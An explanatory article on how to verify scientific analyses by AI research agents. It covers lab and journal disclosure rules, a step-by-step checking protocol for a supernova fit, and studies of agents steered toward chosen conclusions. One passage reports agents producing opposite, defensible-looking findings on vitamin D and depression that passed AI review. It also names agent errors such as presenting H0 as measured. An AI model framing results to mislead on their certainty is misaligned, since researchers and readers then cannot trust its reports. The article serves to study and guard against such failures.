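| Published | A second implementation, 100 recovery tests, blinding where possible, a reference result, an outside review with access to the code, an audit of every number and method statement | A public archive with all of this, plus the prompts, the failed runs, and the check scripts with their output | All authors, with one named person responsible for the data and another for the statistical model |

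The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and no study has tested these exact levels. A number can easily end up at the next level, for instance when someone copies an exploratory ΩΛ into a draft paper. The group should then do the missing checks before anyone signs.

Some groups already have similar rules. The Gureckis Lab's *Lab AI Policy* (2026) requires members to publish all analysis code and the scripts they used to verify it. Another member must be able to run the code on the original data and reproduce the results. In August 2026, the Paris Brain Institute's Data Analysis Core adopted its *ai policy* (2026), which also covers agents that can act on files and systems.

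Only people can sign for an analysis, because an agent cannot take responsibility for it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists who use agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public. Being able to answer such questions is a useful test before signing. For example, someone who cannot explain why the supernova fit has a free magnitude offset should not sign for its statistical model.

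### What scientists want to verify

In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI published the results of interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, their trust in an agent depended on five things:

- validation, or whether they can check the work;
- privacy, especially for data about people;
- objectivity, including whether the agent favours evidence for a preferred idea;
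- accountability, or who stands behind the result;
- transparency about how the agent reached its answer.

Several of the scientists compared AI answers with the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about searches that return only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and what information it had accessed. Nobody can learn these things from a correct final number, so there is good reason to keep logs even when a result matches the reference.

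The interviews do not set a single limit on what agents should do. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* describes a biologist who would not use AI to generate research ideas and an anthropologist who saw potential for automating routine descriptions of methods and results. All 17 interviewees were US researchers from an existing network, and Ai2 calls the study exploratory, so the study shows what some scientists care about but not how common each view is.

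### What journals require

Journal rules so far focus more on disclosure than on checking. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) posted *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation* for its journals on 9 September 2026. The guidelines require authors to disclose any use of language models in preparing a manuscript and to verify AI-generated data, figures and references closely. They also prohibit listing an AI as an author or letting a language model write any part of the manuscript unsupervised. AAS Journals announced in a letter to the community that every new submission would need a disclosure statement from autumn 2026.

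These rules cover only the manuscript and explicitly make no recommendation on using AI to analyse data or write code. An astronomer could follow all of them and still publish a supernova fit that nobody had checked for shared errors, although the paper's authors would remain responsible for its accuracy.

Other journals go further. The *American Journal of Political Science*'s *AI Policy* requires authors to declare AI use in writing code and in processing or analysing data. The managing editor of the Open Journal of Astrophysics writes on the blog telescoper that the journal's approach is similar to a rule for students, who must declare their use of AI and describe how they tested its output. For an agent's analysis, the description of tests is more useful than the declaration, because it helps readers judge the result by showing which kinds of error could remain.

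### The supernova fit at the published level

For a published measurement of ΩΛ from Union2.1, a careful team could proceed as follows.

1. A cosmologist writes the request. It asks for ΩΛ in a flat universe with a free magnitude offset and does not ask for H0. It also specifies the main fit and how many times the agent may run it.
2. One agent downloads the distance table and the covariance matrix with systematic errors. It stops unless the table has 580 rows and the matrix has 580 rows and columns. The cosmologist confirms from the documentation what the redshift column contains and which corrections the distances already include, then signs for the data.
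3. A script shifts the distances by a secret amount. A second agent, which has never had the original table and has no internet access, receives the shifted one.
4. A person checks the written specification against the limiting cases. The second agent then writes the likelihood, and an agent from another model family writes its own version from the same specification. The team continues only if the two log-likelihoods differ by the same constant at every test point.
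5. The agent runs four chains. R-hat has to be at most 1.01, with at least 400 effective samples in both the centre and the tails. In 100 recovery tests, between 58 and 78 of the one-standard-deviation intervals should contain the true value.
6. The agent doubles the range of the offset and changes the shape of the prior on ΩΛ. If ΩΛ moves by more than 0.004, a tenth of its expected error bar, the team finds out why.
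7. A reviewing agent from another model family reruns the fit from the files and turns its objections into tests. A statistician reads the results and signs for the model.
8. The team freezes the code and runs it on the original table. Because Suzuki and colleagues used the same supernovae, the result should be very close to their 0.705 ± 0.04. A difference of more than 0.01 needs an explanation, and if the team changes the code at this point, it reports both values.
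9. A script inserts the numbers into the report. An auditing agent compares every number and every statement about the method with the code and logs, and the authors resolve each mismatch, edit the text and sign.

Most of these steps take little human time, because the fit is small and the agents can do the repetitive work. The first, second and eighth steps depend most on people. In those steps, the team can also prevent the mistakes that agents have made with these data, such as reporting H0 as a measurement or leaving out the systematic errors.

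The paper's disclosure statement could then read:

> Agents based on two language models downloaded the data, wrote and ran the code, and drafted parts of the text. The authors chose the model and the priors, verified the data against the documentation and edited the manuscript. The archive contains the prompts, the logs of all runs and the output of every check. The authors take full responsibility for the results.

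The published distances could still contain an unknown calibration error, so the team should also compare its result with other data. The Pantheon+ supernovae give an ΩΛ of 0.666 ± 0.018, a little less than one standard deviation below the Union2.1 value, although the two collections share some supernovae.

### Whether checking can keep up

Even if one team can check one fit thoroughly, scientists may not be able to check everything that agents produce. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents can increase the number of publishable claims faster than anyone can verify them. Tests eliminate wrong versions of the software an agent writes, but an agent analysing a fixed dataset can keep changing the sample, the model and the statistical test. Each change may add another plausible explanation, and only new measurements can rule out most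 of these.

In one demonstration, two agents analysed the same American health survey. One was told to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (95 per cent interval: 0.023 to 0.068 points lower).

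The two agents' results conflict less than they seem to. Converted to the same units, the second agent's estimate is 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent mainly produced a less precise result and presented it as finding no link. A reader who saw only one report would still get the wrong impression of how certain the evidence is.

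Ordinary review may not reveal that someone steered an agent towards a conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing viewpoints analysed four datasets and reached diverging results, but their analyses passed an AI review at similar rates. Human experts who did not know the source examined 40 of the analyses, and for 31 of these, a majority of the experts found no major methodological error. A complete list of runs and a main analysis chosen in advance protect against steering better than another review of the final version.

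Checking may also be becoming a bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to verify AI output.

On the other side of the dispute, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, found that agents also make reanalysis easy. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, data and main claim from each of 180 published studies and had it analyse each study five times. For 11 studies, it produced no usable effect size. For the other 169, it reached the original conclusion in 80 per cent of cases and came very close to the original effect size in 24 per cent.

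Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies. Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 95 per cent of them, and the human analysts did so in 83 per cent. Claude agreed with the original effect size in 40 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the human analysts. This does not show that Claude was more accurate, because the human analysts were free to choose their own methods. The human project needed 507 analysts and several years for 100 studies, while Holtdirk and colleagues limited each Claude run to five dollars, or 25 dollars per study.

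A mismatch in such a reanalysis could come from a mistake in the paper, a mistake by Claude or a reasonable difference in method. Claude did about as well with only the abstract as with the full paper, which suggests that it often chose its own plausible analysis instead of retracing the original. Holtdirk and colleagues therefore recommend the approach for screening, not as a replacement for experts. The supernova fit is easier to verify by reanalysis, because once the data file, the likelihood and the priors are fixed, two correct programs must agree to within a few thousandths in ΩΛ. If they differ by more than that, at least one is wrong.

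The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Fa and Culjak also want agents to do the checking. They propose that every claim come with the best attempt to refute it, and that journals require a runnable analysis so that a reviewer's agent can try to overturn the main result. Expert time for the cases that agents cannot settle remains scarce. About 45 of the 180 studies had either a different conclusion or no usable result, so an expert would still have to examine a quarter of them. Screening at that rate lets the same experts cover four times as many papers, if the papers that pass need no further attention. If agents increase the number of papers more than fourfold, the backlog will still grow.
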